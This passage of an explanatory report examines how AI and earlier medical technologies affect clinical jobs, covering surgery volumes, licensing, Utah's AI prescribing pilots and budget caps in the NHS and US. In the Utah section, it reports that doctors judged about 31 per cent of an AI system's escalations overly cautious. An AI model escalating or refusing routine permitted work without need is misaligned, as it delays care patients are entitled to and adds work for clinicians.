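The ophthalmologists' figures start in 1995, after most of the cataract boom, but the American Medical Association's counts of office-based ophthalmologists cover the earlier years. Those counts rose by somewhat more than a third between 1980 and 1995, while the population grew by about a sixth, so the number of ophthalmologists per person rose by nearly a fifth. If the whole country followed Olmsted County, each ophthalmologist was doing more than three times as many cataract operations in 1995 as in 1980. The boom added eye surgeons, but most of the extra operations came from each surgeon doing more, and the gain in ophthalmologists per person shrank after 1995.

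Medicare helped push in that direction. It has cut its payment for a cataract operation to about a third of the 1980s amount, according to Ophthalmology Management's *Make your practice declining reimbursement proof*. Ophthalmology Management reports elsewhere that the surgeon's fee for a simple case fell again, from $656 in 2018 to $522 in 2025. Eye surgeons may have responded by operating on more people, as heart surgeons did when Medicare cut the bypass fee. The lower fee also leaves a practice with less money for a second surgeon.

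Some optometrists have probably benefited. Healio's *Practice model may evolve with upcoming ophthalmologist shortage* (2024) describes practices that employ two optometrists for each busy surgeon, which lets the surgeon spend more time operating. But most optometrists work mainly on glasses and contact lenses, which have little to do with cataracts. The size of the increase in their number is also uncertain. Healio gives figures of 36,000 in 1996 and about 43,000 in 2024, a rise of 19 per cent, slower than population growth.

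The American Medical Association counted roughly 14,000 office-based orthopaedic surgeons around 1990 and 19,000 around 2010. Their number grew by about a third while the population grew by a quarter and Medicare's knee replacements more than doubled. As in eye surgery, a large rise in output came with a small rise in surgeons per head.

### Smears and dictated notes

Cytotechnologists examine cervical smears under a microscope for abnormal cells. In 2003 American regulators approved a machine that scans each slide and selects the areas that most need checking. Federal rules limit a cytotechnologist to 100 slides a day but count a slide as half if the person checks only those areas, so in principle output per worker could double. In 2012 American guidelines settled on a smear every three years for most women. Many doctors had previously offered one every year. Together the two changes could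 cut the work to a sixth, although many women had never followed the yearly schedule and many doctors were slow to drop it.

Testing for the human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes nearly all cervical cancers, then removed the need to read most of the remaining slides. A laboratory machine runs the HPV test, and a person examines cells only if it is positive. Australia switched in December 2017, replacing a smear every two years with an HPV test every five. A woman who attends every time now has about 10 tests in her life instead of 26. If one in ten is positive, someone reads about one routine slide for her. England finished its switch in 2019 and went from about fifty laboratories to eight. Many screeners left before the change because they expected job losses, which caused a shortage. The National Audit Office reported a backlog of nearly 100,000 samples in October 2018.

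No official American series counts cytotechnologists separately, so their employment has to be inferred from the slides. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics does count medical transcriptionists, who type up doctors' dictated notes, and put their number at about 95,000 in 2010 and 57,000 in 2016, a fall of 40 per cent. Speech recognition first turned typists into editors of a machine's draft, then let doctors dictate straight into the record and correct the text themselves. Speech recognition doesn't account for all of the lost jobs, because electronic records with ready-made templates also replaced some dictation and some of the typing moved to India.

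The Bureau had expected the number of transcriptionists to grow by 6 per cent between 2010 and 2020, because an ageing population would need more care and therefore more notes. Americans did get more care, but the forecast was wrong because the Bureau assumed that each note would still need as much work from transcriptionists.

### Why these jobs shrank

Neither service had much room for treatment expansion. Once every woman in the age range has been tested, a cheaper test adds no patients, and a lower price does not lead a clinic to order a second copy of a transcript. Untreated cataracts and painful knees, by contrast, were common in 1980.

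The payers also wanted fewer smears. Health authorities lengthened the interval between tests because frequent testing found many harmless changes that led to unnecessary treatment. When a payer is trying to reduce the volume of a service, a productivity gain reduces hours of work further.

Both jobs consisted almost entirely of the task the machine took over. A general surgeon who loses ulcer operations still has hernias and gallbladders to operate on, while a transcriptionist who loses dictation has almost no other work. Radiologists are somewhere in between, because they read images but also perform procedures and advise other doctors.

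### Take out what would have grown anyway

Ageing, wider insurance and better quality can raise volume on their own, as rising incomes can. The effect of ageing is the easiest to remove, by using rates within an age group instead of totals. For knee replacements, this lowers the growth from 162 to 99 per cent.

Wider insurance can increase the number of operations without any new technology. *An epidemic of cataract surgery in Korea* attributes a boom there to private insurance. The rate of cataract surgery among people under 65 doubled between 2016 and 2020, from 328 to 664 per 100,000, while the rate among older people fell slightly. But in Olmsted County, nearly everyone over 65 already had Medicare in 1980, so new insurance explains little of the rise there.

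Better quality is harder to account for, because it came from the same inventions that saved labour. Whether to subtract the growth it caused depends on the AI tool. The cataract record is a fair guide to a tool that makes treatment noticeably better or easier for patients. For a tool that only saves the clinic time, the growth from better quality has to be subtracted. Little growth is then left, because the cataract operation never got cheaper.

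A comparison with similar services that had no new technology, such as the hernia and appendix operations in Legorreta's study, removes several of these influences at once. It doesn't remove the effect of a backlog, because the rise in the first two years may include people who had been putting off treatment for ten. Correcting for that requires a longer data series.

Old workforce forecasts are worth checking too. Experts got the direction wrong for eye care, even though cataract surgery was about as well documented as any procedure in medicine. RAND's *Estimating Eye Care Provider Supply and Workforce Requirements* (Lee, Jackson and Relles, 1995) compared supply with need up to 2010 and found a large surplus of American eye care providers. The result depended heavily on assumptions about how ophthalmologists and optometrists would divide the work. By 2023 the worry was a shortage, and *Ophthalmology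 Workforce Projections in the United States, 2020 to 2035* (2023) projected a loss of 2,650 full-time ophthalmologists over those fifteen years.

### Khullar's case for a larger clinical workforce

Dhruv Khullar, a physician and health policy researcher at Weill Cornell Medicine, published the best-known argument from these cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine* on 29 August 2026. He argues that AI agents could lead to more clinicians in the long run, though he accepts that some types of health care job may disappear. Weill Cornell Medicine's *How Will AI Impact the Future of the Clinical Workforce?* summarises his argument.

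Khullar gives cataract surgery and joint replacement as examples of the Jevons paradox. Both became safer and took less clinical effort, and many more patients had them. Khullar expects something similar from AI, especially if developers price it close to what it costs to run and care becomes cheaper overall.

The examples are good evidence of rising output, but they support a weaker claim about employment. Surgeons kept their jobs and grew somewhat in number while doing far more operations. The numbers of ophthalmologists and orthopaedic surgeons each grew by about a third over fifteen to twenty years, much of it in line with population. That is evidence against a forecast of mass unemployment among surgeons, but the workforce grew far less than the number of operations. Cataract surgery doesn't support the price mechanism, because the cost of an operation stayed flat.

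Khullar also invokes the "lump of labour" fallacy, the mistaken belief that there is a fixed amount of work to share out. AI may lead to treatments and specialties that don't exist yet, as earlier technology did. This is a good reply to predictions of permanent unemployment across the economy, but the amount of work in a single occupation can be nearly fixed. The number of smears to read depended almost entirely on the number of women and the screening interval, and new kinds of medical work did not bring back the lost smear reading.

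Khullar's remaining argument is the O-ring theory, under which clinicians keep their jobs only while they improve the result at the step left to them. A *JAMA* essay published two weeks before Khullar's casts doubt on this by suggesting that in parts of medicine AI working alone may come to outperform doctors who use AI, according to Physicians Practice's *AI alone may outperform your care team by 2030* (2026). If that happens, a supervising doctor would make the service worse, and hospitals would keep one only for legal reasons or because patients want it. The essay is a forecast, and the doubt applies more to diagnosis than to surgery.

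In *Will The AI Jobpocalypse Hit Healthcare?*, Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at UCSF, calls administrative and operational jobs the most susceptible to replacement and writes that cuts have already begun. Khullar's claim is about clinicians, so both could be right. A hospital could employ more doctors but fewer people in total.

Khullar's forecast would look stronger if AI, like the implanted lens, made care so much easier to undergo that people stopped putting it off. Note-taking software doesn't make care easier to undergo, because the appointment lasts as long as before. A program that diagnosed rashes from phone photographs would, and might well bring in many people who now ignore their rashes. But that program might do the whole consultation without a clinician, in which case the extra patients would add work only for the clinicians who treat the conditions it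 finds.

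## Licensing, training places and who may do the extra work

When a cheaper medical service attracts more patients, the law largely decides who treats them. If new workers can enter freely, the extra demand creates jobs. If the number of doctors can't grow, it raises their pay or lengthens the queue. If AI may act without a doctor, software does most of the extra work.

### The same demand under different rules

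Suppose a region has 100 doctors who each see 10 patients a day for 48 minutes each. As in the running example, a visit costs 100 dollars, half of it for the doctor's time, and AI cuts the doctor's time per patient by 30 per cent, which lowers the price to 85 dollars. If the price elasticity of demand were 3, an unrealistically high figure chosen to favour job growth, the number of patients would rise from 1,000 to 1,628 a day and the region would need 114 doctors.

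If training places are full and the region can't add the other 14 doctors, the existing 100 can treat 1,429 patients a day, so output grows only as much as productivity does. Where clinics set their own prices, the price settles at about 89 dollars, where only 1,429 people want to come. The extra 4 dollars a visit goes to the doctors, whose daily pay rises by about 11 per cent. If a public payer fixes the fee at 85 dollars instead, pay stays the same and about 200 people a day join a queue, until the wait deters enough of them.

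A rule that a licensed person must sign each result works differently, because it limits how far AI can cut hours. The minimum time the rule requires per case is the signature floor. If the AI does everything except a six-minute review and signature, a doctor can finish at most 80 patients in an eight-hour day, however good the AI becomes.

If the AI is allowed to act by itself, there is no longer a minimum amount of doctor time per patient. A doctor who checks one case in ten, for six minutes each, spends an average of 36 seconds per patient.

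| Rule | Doctor's minutes per patient | Price at elasticity 3 | Doctors needed, elasticity 3 | Doctors needed, elasticity 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 48 | $100 | 100 | 100 |
| AI helps, free entry | 34 | $85 | 114 | 72 |
| AI helps, entry capped at 100 | 34 | $89 | 100 | 72 |
| Doctor signs every result | 6 | $56 | 70 | 14 |
| Doctor checks one in ten | 0.6 | $51 | 10 | 1 or 2 |

Even with very elastic demand, the signature rule leaves only 70 doctors. Hours per patient fall by almost 90 per cent, but the price falls by only 44 per cent because doctors' time is half the cost. In the last column, at roughly the elasticity RAND measured, the cap on entry makes no difference because clinics want fewer than 100 doctors.

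The minimum number of jobs that a signature requirement protects depends on how long people spend on each review before signing. If competition or boredom shortens the review from six minutes to one, the rule protects a sixth as many jobs, even though the law hasn't changed.

### How many doctors the United States can train

An American medical graduate has to complete a residency, several years of supervised hospital training, before practising independently. Medicare is the largest federal funder of this training and paid an estimated 21.2 billion dollars for it in fiscal year 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Medicare Graduate Medical Education, 2025* (2025). In 1997 Congress limited the number of residents Medicare would pay for at each hospital to the number that hospital had trained in 1996.

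Congress first relaxed the cap in its year-end spending laws for 2021 and 2023, which together added 1,200 posts (Becker's Hospital Review, *109 hospitals receiving new Medicare-backed residency slots*). CMS awarded 200 of them to 99 hospitals in November 2026 (Taylor, 2026, *CMS adds 200 residency slots to 99 hospitals*). The 1,200 posts equal about 1 per cent of the roughly 112,000 medical residents Medicare's direct payments support. If a residency lasts four years on average, they add around 300 new doctors a year.

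However, the cap limits only the subsidy. Hospitals can train more residents at their own expense, and hospitals that start teaching for the first time get a new cap. The number of residents in accredited programmes grew from just under 100,000 in the late 1990s to more than 160,000 in the mid-2020s, partly because the count came to include osteopathic programmes. The supply of doctors does respond, but slowly, because someone who starts medical school in 2026 will finish a residency between about 2033 and 2037. It is therefore reasonable to treat the number of American doctors as fixed over five years but not over twenty.

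The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that projects the health workforce, expects a shortage of 141,160 full-time doctors in 2038, according to the Advisory Board's *Which specialties will be hit hardest by the physician shortage?* (2026). The Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC), which represents medical schools and teaching hospitals, projected a shortage of 13,500 to 86,000 doctors by 2036 and warned that it would be larger if expected investments in training weren't made.

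The country has roughly a million doctors, so the shortage HRSA estimates is about 14 per cent of the workforce. If every doctor saw 1.7 per cent more patients, the gain measured for AI scribes, that would add the work of about 17,000 doctors, enough to cover the AAMC's lowest estimate of the shortage but only an eighth of HRSA's. If every doctor spent 30 per cent less time on each patient, that would add the work of about 430,000 doctors, three times HRSA's estimate. The shortage could therefore absorb gains like those measured so far without reducing the number of jobs for doctors, but not the gains many people expect from AI.

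The projections are shaky. HRSA's previous edition projected a shortage of 187,130 physicians in 2037, according to *The National Physician Shortage* (2025). The next edition's estimate, for 2038, was a quarter lower. The AAMC Research and Action Institute concedes that projections over the past two decades "have not been precisely accurate". It has also reported early results from a model built with RAND, in which moving tasks to other staff greatly reduces the shortage of primary care doctors but helps less in other specialties.

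The supply of doctors relative to need also varies widely around the national average, by place and by specialty. HRSA expects rural and small-town areas to have 42 per cent of the doctors they need in 2038, and metropolitan areas 95 per cent (Becker's Physician Leadership, *The physician shortage by specialty*). It expects the country to have 72 per cent of the ophthalmologists it needs and 116 per cent of the emergency doctors (Today's Hospitalist, *Physician shortage*). An emergency department that adopts AI may start with more doctors than it needs, and an eye clinic with too few.

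### What licences do to employment

The best estimate of how a licence affects jobs comes from Morris Kleiner and Evan Soltas's *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (2023), which compares occupations that some states license and others don't. Licensing raised wages by about 15 per cent and hours per worker by about 3 per cent, but cut employment by about 29 per cent, so total hours fell by about 27 per cent. Licensing also raised prices, but Kleiner and Soltas estimate that customers valued the service more, by enough to offset about 80 per cent of the increase.

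This fits the capped case in the worked example, where fewer people earn more. But the estimate can't be applied directly to doctors, because every state licenses them, leaving no unlicensed state for comparison. It also describes a licence's effect over decades, whereas a forecast for AI depends on how an existing licence affects the response to new demand.

Nurse practitioners provide evidence closer to medicine. They are nurses with a postgraduate degree who examine patients, diagnose and prescribe. Their scope of practice (the tasks a licensed profession may legally perform) varies by state. More than half the states let them work independently, while the others require some involvement from a doctor. That requirement resembles a signature rule, except that the doctor oversees another person's work.

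Kleiner and colleagues (2016), in *Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements*, found that stricter licensing rules raised the price of a routine child check-up by 3 to 16 per cent. Where only doctors could prescribe controlled drugs, nurse practitioners worked fewer hours for lower pay, and doctors worked more hours for higher pay. The researchers found no effect on infant deaths or malpractice premiums. Jeffrey Traczynski and Victoria Udalova (2018) found that letting nurse practitioners work independently led to more routine check-ups and fewer emergency visits for conditions a clinic could have treated.

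Widening scope of practice mostly moves work from one occupation to another. At a demand elasticity of 0.2, even a 16 per cent price cut would raise volume by only about 3 per cent, too little to change total employment much.

Wider scope can also make care worse. In *The Productivity of Professions*, David Chan and Yiqun Chen (2022) studied emergency departments run by the Veterans Health Administration, where chance largely determined whether a patient saw a nurse practitioner or a doctor. Patients who saw a nurse practitioner stayed 11 per cent longer and had 20 per cent more preventable hospital admissions over the next month. Emergency patients are sicker than children at a check-up, which probably explains much of the difference between the studies. For the same reason, evidence that AI renews prescriptions safely is little evidence that it could run an emergency department.

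### Utah lets AI prescribe

Utah has gone further than most places in letting AI act without a doctor approving each case. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax a state rule for one company for up to 12 months and extend that period twice. The agency that regulates the profession must agree each time, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

The first company, Doctronic, renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs at $4 a renewal, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. A doctor must have written the original prescription, and the AI can't change the dose. Legion Health renews prescriptions for some psychiatric drugs. In October 2026 Nolla Health became the first to issue new prescriptions, for mild to moderate acne in adults, through an app with a $4.99 subscription, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe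 acne treatments*.

| Company | Doctor approves before the AI prescribes | Doctor reviews afterwards | Later checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | First 250 renewals in each drug group | Next 1,000 | Random sample |
| Legion Health | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 | Monthly random sample |
| Nolla Health | First 100 patients | Next 500, daily | Weekly sample |

Published descriptions of the stages differ. Doctronic told Fierce Healthcare (*Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*) that only 10 per cent of cases would be checked in its second stage. For Nolla, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) gives the stages in the table, but the state describes a stricter process in which two doctors approve each early prescription and the AI must agree with doctors at least 95 per cent of the time before advancing.

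In all the pilots, a licensed doctor's name stays on every prescription, even after doctors stop reviewing each one. The doctor remains responsible, but that responsibility no longer takes up time with each patient, so the need for a doctor's signature no longer sets a minimum number of doctors.

When doctors no longer have to sign every result, their work depends on how often the AI passes cases to them. In Doctronic's first five months, when doctors still reviewed everything, the AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and escalated the other 28 per cent. Reviewing doctors thought 31 per cent of those escalations were overly cautious. If the company removed only those, 19 per cent of cases would still need a doctor. In the worked example, spending the full 48 minutes on 19 per cent of patients averages 9 minutes across all patients, more than the six minutes needed to sign each result.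 An autonomous system that hands over one case in five can therefore require more doctors than one in which a doctor quickly signs every result. A renewal takes far less than 48 minutes, but the comparison depends on the share of the original time that doctors still spend, not on how long that time was.

Automated renewals may also reduce doctors' other work. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of law and health policy, points out in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) that doctors use an expiring prescription as a reason to have patients come in for a check-up. If patients stop coming, doctors lose the visit as well as the paperwork. Utah limits this by requiring patients to see a clinician after a set number of refills.

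### Is it safe, and who gains access?

In April 2026 Utah's medical licensing board called for the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot, which it had learned of only after it went live. The board wrote that the programme "potentially places Utah citizens at risk", according to Axios' *Future of Health Care* (2026). The state refused and set up a joint working group with the board. Mello objects that before launch there was little evidence on how well the system worked and no plan for an independent evaluation. The state has since started an independent review.

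In the first five months, reviewing doctors agreed with 91 per cent of the AI's recommendations to renew. When a second doctor also reviewed the disputed cases, at least one of the two approved the renewal 97 per cent of the time. These results are encouraging, but the reviewers worked for Doctronic. The state's progress report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, recorded no serious safety incidents after about three months and no robust evidence yet of benefits.

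The pilots are also too small to rule out rare harm. If 250 cases pass without a serious error, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2 per cent, by the usual statistical rule. After 1,250 such cases it could be 0.24 per cent, or 2,400 serious errors in a million renewals. Doctors also make mistakes with renewals, so the pilots' error rate should be compared with theirs, which the pilots don't measure.

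The case for access is that many patients currently get no care. Utah's AI office says most of the state's counties are short of mental health providers, which leaves up to 500,000 residents without adequate access. Doctronic's founders argue that relying on a system that can't meet demand is the greatest risk. That seems right for patients in a county with no psychiatrist, but the gain is mostly convenience for insured patients in Salt Lake City who would otherwise message their own doctor.

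Better access doesn't necessarily create jobs. Nolla's app does nearly all the work for new patients, and dermatologists lose visits from any existing patients who switch to it. Nolla expects dermatologists to spend that time on patients at risk of skin cancer instead, which is plausible while they have long waiting lists. Dermatology practices would then keep their doctors but have less reason to hire more.

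The pilots' legal status may also be uncertain. The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that Utah can waive its own rules but not federal ones. She asks whether Nolla's software is a medical device that needed approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and whether federal law lets anyone but a licensed human prescribe. The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene in the renewal programme, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

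### States that keep AI out of therapy

Illinois took the opposite approach to mental health. An August 2025 law bars companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for scheduling, billing and, with the client's consent, notes from recorded sessions. They may not let it talk to clients as a therapist or make treatment decisions by itself, and the state can fine violators up to $10,000. A Nevada law passed the same year stops companies from presenting an AI system as able to provide mental health care. Utah's 2025 law instead requires a mental health chatbot to tell people that it is AI and limits what it can do with their personal information.

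Illinois in effect requires a therapist for the whole session. If a therapist spends 50 minutes with a client and 10 on notes, AI can save at most 10 of the 60 minutes. The rule protects therapists from direct replacement, but they can see at most 20 per cent more clients without shortening sessions, so long waiting lists stay largely the same. People can also still take their problems to a general-purpose chatbot, which costs less and has no waiting list. Jobs could shrink if enough clients do that, though nobody has shown that they do on a large scale. Utah's disclosure rule adds almost no labour to each conversation and so protects few jobs.

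### A licence for the AI

In *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI*, published in *JAMA* in the spring of 2026, Alon Bergman, Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel proposed a national alternative for AI that makes decisions about care without a clinician reviewing each case. They argue that the FDA's rules, written for drugs and devices, suit such AI badly because it is general-purpose and keeps changing. They would license it roughly as states license doctors.

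Bergman described the steps to Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health economics institute. The AI would first have to match or beat the median recent human candidate on all three parts of the US medical licensing exam and on any relevant specialty exams. It would then work under supervision in a particular clinic, like a resident, while clinicians reviewed a set number of its cases. If it did well enough, it would get a licence for defined tasks in that setting and would have to renew the licence every year or two. A new federal Office of Clinical AI Oversight, funded by developers' fees, would run the system, and its certification would bind the states.

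Bergman argues that using AI to make existing clinicians more productive can't close a gap of tens of thousands of doctors, because the number of clinicians limits the result. On this view, only systems that work with little or no supervision add real capacity. The capped case only partly supports the first claim, since the 100 doctors could still treat 43 per cent more patients. But the measured gain from scribes is much smaller, so Bergman is probably right about today's tools.

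The proposal would add some work for clinicians during the supervised period. Afterwards, it would remove nearly all review of individual cases, leaving clinicians to monitor the AI and handle the cases it handed over. But because each licence covers one setting, every new clinic would need its own trial. This would slow the spread of AI as residency slows the entry of doctors, though for months rather than a decade. Bergman's example is a rural health centre that has already lost most of its doctors, so the AI would displace few. In a well-staffed city, the same kind of licence would threaten many more jobs. Emanuel told Axios that there will be "some displacement, absolutely".

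Other proposals would go further in letting AI do clinical work. The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill in Congress, would let AI prescribe without human sign-off, according to *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025). ALEC's *Clinical AI Services Act*, a model bill from a group that drafts legislation for state lawmakers, would make autonomous AI a new class of health care provider, with state-funded payment. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) would add a finding that states must not use regulation to protect the incomes of the people who now do the work.

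Under the Cicero bill, a state could require a doctor's signature for safety but not to save jobs. The state could then keep the requirement only as long as doctors' checks improved the results. Emanuel thinks these checks may stop helping as the AI becomes more accurate, according to Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*. He also notes that malpractice and payment rules for autonomous AI are still undeveloped, which will slow its use whatever licensing rules allow.

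## Budget caps and insurers' limits on volume

Even when patients want more of a cheaper service and the law lets more people provide it, a government or an insurer usually has to pay for the extra volume. Governments often set a budget cap, a fixed limit on what a payer or provider may spend in a period. Insurers more often review individual services and refuse to pay for some of them.

### What a fixed budget does to jobs

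Suppose a public clinic receives 10 million dollars a year and spends all of it on staff, who each earn 50,000 dollars. It can therefore employ 200 people. Each person treats 500 patients a year, so the clinic treats 100,000. If AI then cuts the hours per patient by 30 per cent, the clinic can still afford only 200 people, so employment stays the same, but they now treat about 143,000 patients a year, an increase of 43 per cent.

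This is Bessen's condition with an elasticity of 1, because total spending stays the same and labour is the only cost. It holds regardless of how patients respond to price, as long as enough untreated people are waiting to fill the new appointments.

If the clinic has to buy the software, the money comes out of payroll. The clinic also cuts jobs if the payer keeps part of the saving by reducing the budget. The last three rows assume that the AI costs $500,000 a year.

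| Case | Budget | Staff | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $10m | 200 | 100,000 |
| Free AI, budget spent in full | $10m | 200 | 143,000 |
| AI costs $0.5m, budget spent in full | $10m | 190 | 136,000 |
| Payer takes back half the saving | $8.75m | 165 | 118,000 |
| Payer takes back all of it | $7.5m | 140 | 100,000 |

The software eliminates 10 jobs at the clinic, and the payer's decision eliminates up to 50 more. So in a capped service, the finance ministry's plan for the saving is the most useful thing to find out.

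Labour is rarely the only cost. If half of the clinic's budget goes on drugs and tests for each patient, the saving pays for only 18 per cent more patients, and headcount falls by 18 per cent even though the clinic spends its whole budget. If that half goes on rent instead, which doesn't grow with the number of patients, headcount stays the same.

### The NHS in England

The Treasury sets the budget of England's National Health Service (NHS) several years ahead, and there is no shortage of patients. Only about 65 per cent of waits for planned treatment are under 18 weeks, against a target of 92 per cent, and referrals are rising (Kirby, 2026, *NHS likely to fall ‘a long way short’ of waiting times target*). On recent trends, the Health Foundation, a think tank, expects that in 2029 hospitals will treat 92 per cent of patients within 35 weeks. For years to come, any time AI saves could go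 to patients already on the list.

NHS England published its last full staffing plan, the *NHS Long Term Workforce Plan* (2023), when local services had more than 112,000 vacancies. According to the House of Commons Library, the plan aimed to raise headcount by 60 per cent by 2036/37, which is a little over 3 per cent a year.

The next government rejected that path. In its ten-year health plan, *Fit for the Future* (2025), the Department of Health and Social Care promised that new technology would free staff from administration. The government expects fewer staff in 2035 than the 2023 plan projected and wants productivity to grow 2 per cent a year for three years, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Streeting pledges autumn workforce plan as MPs discuss ten-year health plan*. The 2035 workforce could still be larger than today's. Wes Streeting, then health secretary, told MPs that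 at the old plan's rate of growth the whole country would work for the NHS by the end of the century. But growth of 3.2 per cent a year from today's 1.5 million would give about 15 million staff in 2100, roughly a quarter of England's population.

It is still unknown how the government arrived at its lower number. In July 2025 an MP asked for the productivity assumptions behind it, and the minister replied that they would appear in a new workforce plan by the end of that year, according to Parallel Parliament's *NHS* (2025). The plan was then delayed to spring 2026. PoliticsHome's *The NHS workforce debate is focused on the wrong questions* (2026) reported on 3 December 2026 that the plan was expected in the new year.

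The 2 per cent target looks optimistic. NHS productivity grew by 0.6 per cent a year between 1996/97 and 2018/19, according to the Health Foundation's *Getting the next workforce plan right* (2026). Experts the foundation consulted in 2025 expected 0.7 per cent a year over the next five years and 1.0 per cent over the decade. Hospital productivity may grow faster until hospitals recover what they lost in the pandemic.

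Under a fixed budget, missing the productivity target mainly affects patients. The 2025 Spending Review raised the NHS's day-to-day budget by about 3 per cent a year above inflation. If pay rises 1 per cent a year above inflation, the NHS can afford roughly 2 per cent more staff each year. Care would then grow by about 4 per cent a year if productivity grows by 2 per cent, and by about 2.7 per cent if productivity grows by 0.7 per cent. If need grows by 3 per cent a year, the waiting list shrinks at the higher productivity rate and lengthens at the lower one, but headcount is the same.

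Jobs are at risk if the government counts on the 2 per cent in advance and sets a smaller staffing budget to match. Sarah Woolnough, who runs the King's Fund, a health policy charity, told the doctors' magazine Pulse that the government was "placing a large bet on technology" and that losing it could lead to an even larger staffing crisis. That seems right, though the crisis would be a shortage of staff relative to patients, and the NHS couldn't hire enough people to fix it without more money. More money looks unlikely. *Burnham and Healey extinguish NHS funding hopes* (Lister, 2026) reports that the prime minister and chancellor told the health secretary in October 2026 to expect little relief.

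Pay matters as much as technology because headcount is the budget divided by the wage. In its evidence to the body that recommends doctors' pay, DHSC warned that awards above what it could afford would force it to cut back other plans. *100,000 NHS jobs at risk* (2026), an article by the campaign group Keep Our NHS Public, repeats a *Guardian* journalist's 2025 warning that cuts and restructuring could eliminate 100,000 posts. The figure is a warning, not a count, and the group says even campaigners doubted it at first. The article attributes the possible losses to the budget, not to AI.

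In its *Medium Term Planning Framework*, NHS England, which runs the service, says it will put savings from less bureaucracy back into frontline services and staff. That would keep the NHS near the second or third row of the table. But NHS England already deducted 2 per cent for expected efficiency from the prices it set for hospitals' work in 2025/26, which takes back part of the saving before hospitals have made it.

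The software costs money too. The NHS is rolling out AI tools within a £10 billion programme (Aldane, 2026, *NHS to use AI for faster care delivery*). That sum would pay for about 60,000 staff for three years, at £55,000 each a year. Hospitals can't simply make that swap, because the Treasury keeps investment separate from day-to-day spending, but taxpayers fund both.

Staff may also spend the freed time on things other than treating more patients. The Health Foundation asked clinicians what they would do with a spare hour, and 27 per cent chose patient care, 17 per cent less overtime and 13 per cent improving services. Given three spare hours, they most often chose improving services. Under a fixed budget, how staff use the time would affect the waiting list but not headcount.

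### Hospital budgets in Maryland

Maryland has come closest to this arrangement in the United States. Since 2014, a state commission has set each hospital's annual revenue from all insurers in advance. Hospitals raise their charges if they treat fewer patients than expected and lower them if they treat more, so that their revenue matches the budget. An extra patient therefore adds almost no revenue, although the commission adjusts later budgets when patients move between hospitals.

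A hospital on a fixed budget keeps what it doesn't spend. If AI saves it a tenth of its nursing hours, using those hours to treat more patients earns it little, while leaving posts empty adds directly to its margin. The NHS has a reason to spend the saving on care, because it has a long waiting list that ministers want shortened, but a Maryland hospital with no waiting list has a reason to employ fewer people.

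Researchers disagree about whether volumes fell. RTI International, which evaluated the scheme for CMS, found in 2019 that hospital spending on Medicare patients had grown about 4 per cent less than in comparison areas. Some of that difference was automatic, because the state capped hospitals' revenue. Eric Roberts and colleagues (*JAMA Internal Medicine*, 2018) studied hospital use itself and found no consistent evidence that the budgets had reduced it in the first two years, which is a short time for hospitals to change how they work. Their results depended on whether they assumed that Maryland's earlier trends would have continued. Neither team set out to measure employment.

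A cap that many doctors share can instead raise the volume of services. In *The treadmill effect in a fixed budget system* (2006), Andrea Benstetter and Achim Wambach analysed German office doctors, who earned points for each service and were paid from a common pot. The more points all doctors claimed, the less each point was worth, so each doctor had to do more to keep the same income. Total spending stayed within the cap while volume rose. From 1997 to 2015, a similar formula in the United States was meant to cut all doctors' Medicare fees if total spending on doctors exceeded a target. No single doctor had a reason to hold back, spending exceeded the target, and Congress cancelled the resulting cuts 17 times before abolishing the formula.

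### Budget neutrality and new AI codes

Medicare's budget neutrality rule offsets the expected spending effects of CMS's own decisions, but it doesn't limit how many patients doctors see. When CMS changes the relative values of services and expects the change to raise or lower spending by more than 20 million dollars a year, it must offset the effect, usually by changing the conversion factor. The efficiency adjustment follows this rule. If AI lets doctors see 5 per cent more Medicare patients, Medicare pays the full fee for all of them.

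The rule does affect new payments for AI. Medicare spends roughly 90 billion dollars a year under the doctors' fee schedule. If CMS added billing codes for AI analysis and expected doctors to bill 900 million dollars a year for them, it would have to cut every other fee by about 1 per cent. Clinics that don't use the software would lose income to those that do, and would have slightly less money for staff.

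If CMS overestimates how often a new payment will be claimed, doctors can lose money permanently. In 2024 it introduced an extra payment for complex office visits. CMS expected doctors to claim the payment for 38 per cent of visits, so it cut all fees by about 2 per cent to cover the cost. Doctors claimed it far less often, but CMS left the cut in place in the fee schedules for the next two years.

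### The Medicaid cuts

The Congressional Budget Office estimates that the July 2025 budget law will reduce federal Medicaid spending by about $911 billion over ten years. From January 2027, many adults will have to show 80 hours of work or similar activity a month to qualify. The law also limits the hospital taxes that states use to fund their share of the cost. The Budget Office expects 10 million more uninsured people in 2034, about 7.5 million of them because of the Medicaid changes.

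The Oregon lottery gives a rough idea of how much care they would give up. Gaining Medicaid raised people's health spending by about 25 per cent, so losing it should cut their spending by about 20 per cent. Those 7.5 million people are about 2 per cent of the population, so national use of care would fall by less than half a per cent.

The effect on hospitals will be much larger than that, because the uninsured seldom pay their bills in full. A hospital may still do four-fifths of the work for these patients and lose most of the payment. A hospital in a poor rural county, where Medicaid covers much of the population, may have to close a ward. Finkelstein's evidence that Medicare's arrival led new hospitals to open is a reason to fear that hospitals will close when coverage falls.

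States, which have to balance their budgets, can also cut fees. Idaho lowered its Medicaid fees by 4 per cent in September 2025, before most of the federal cuts took effect. A hospital in that position can use AI savings to cover a deficit, and will probably treat the same patients with fewer staff, as in the last row of the table. The Democrats who take over Congress in January 2027 may try to soften the law, but they would need the president's signature.

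### Prior authorization

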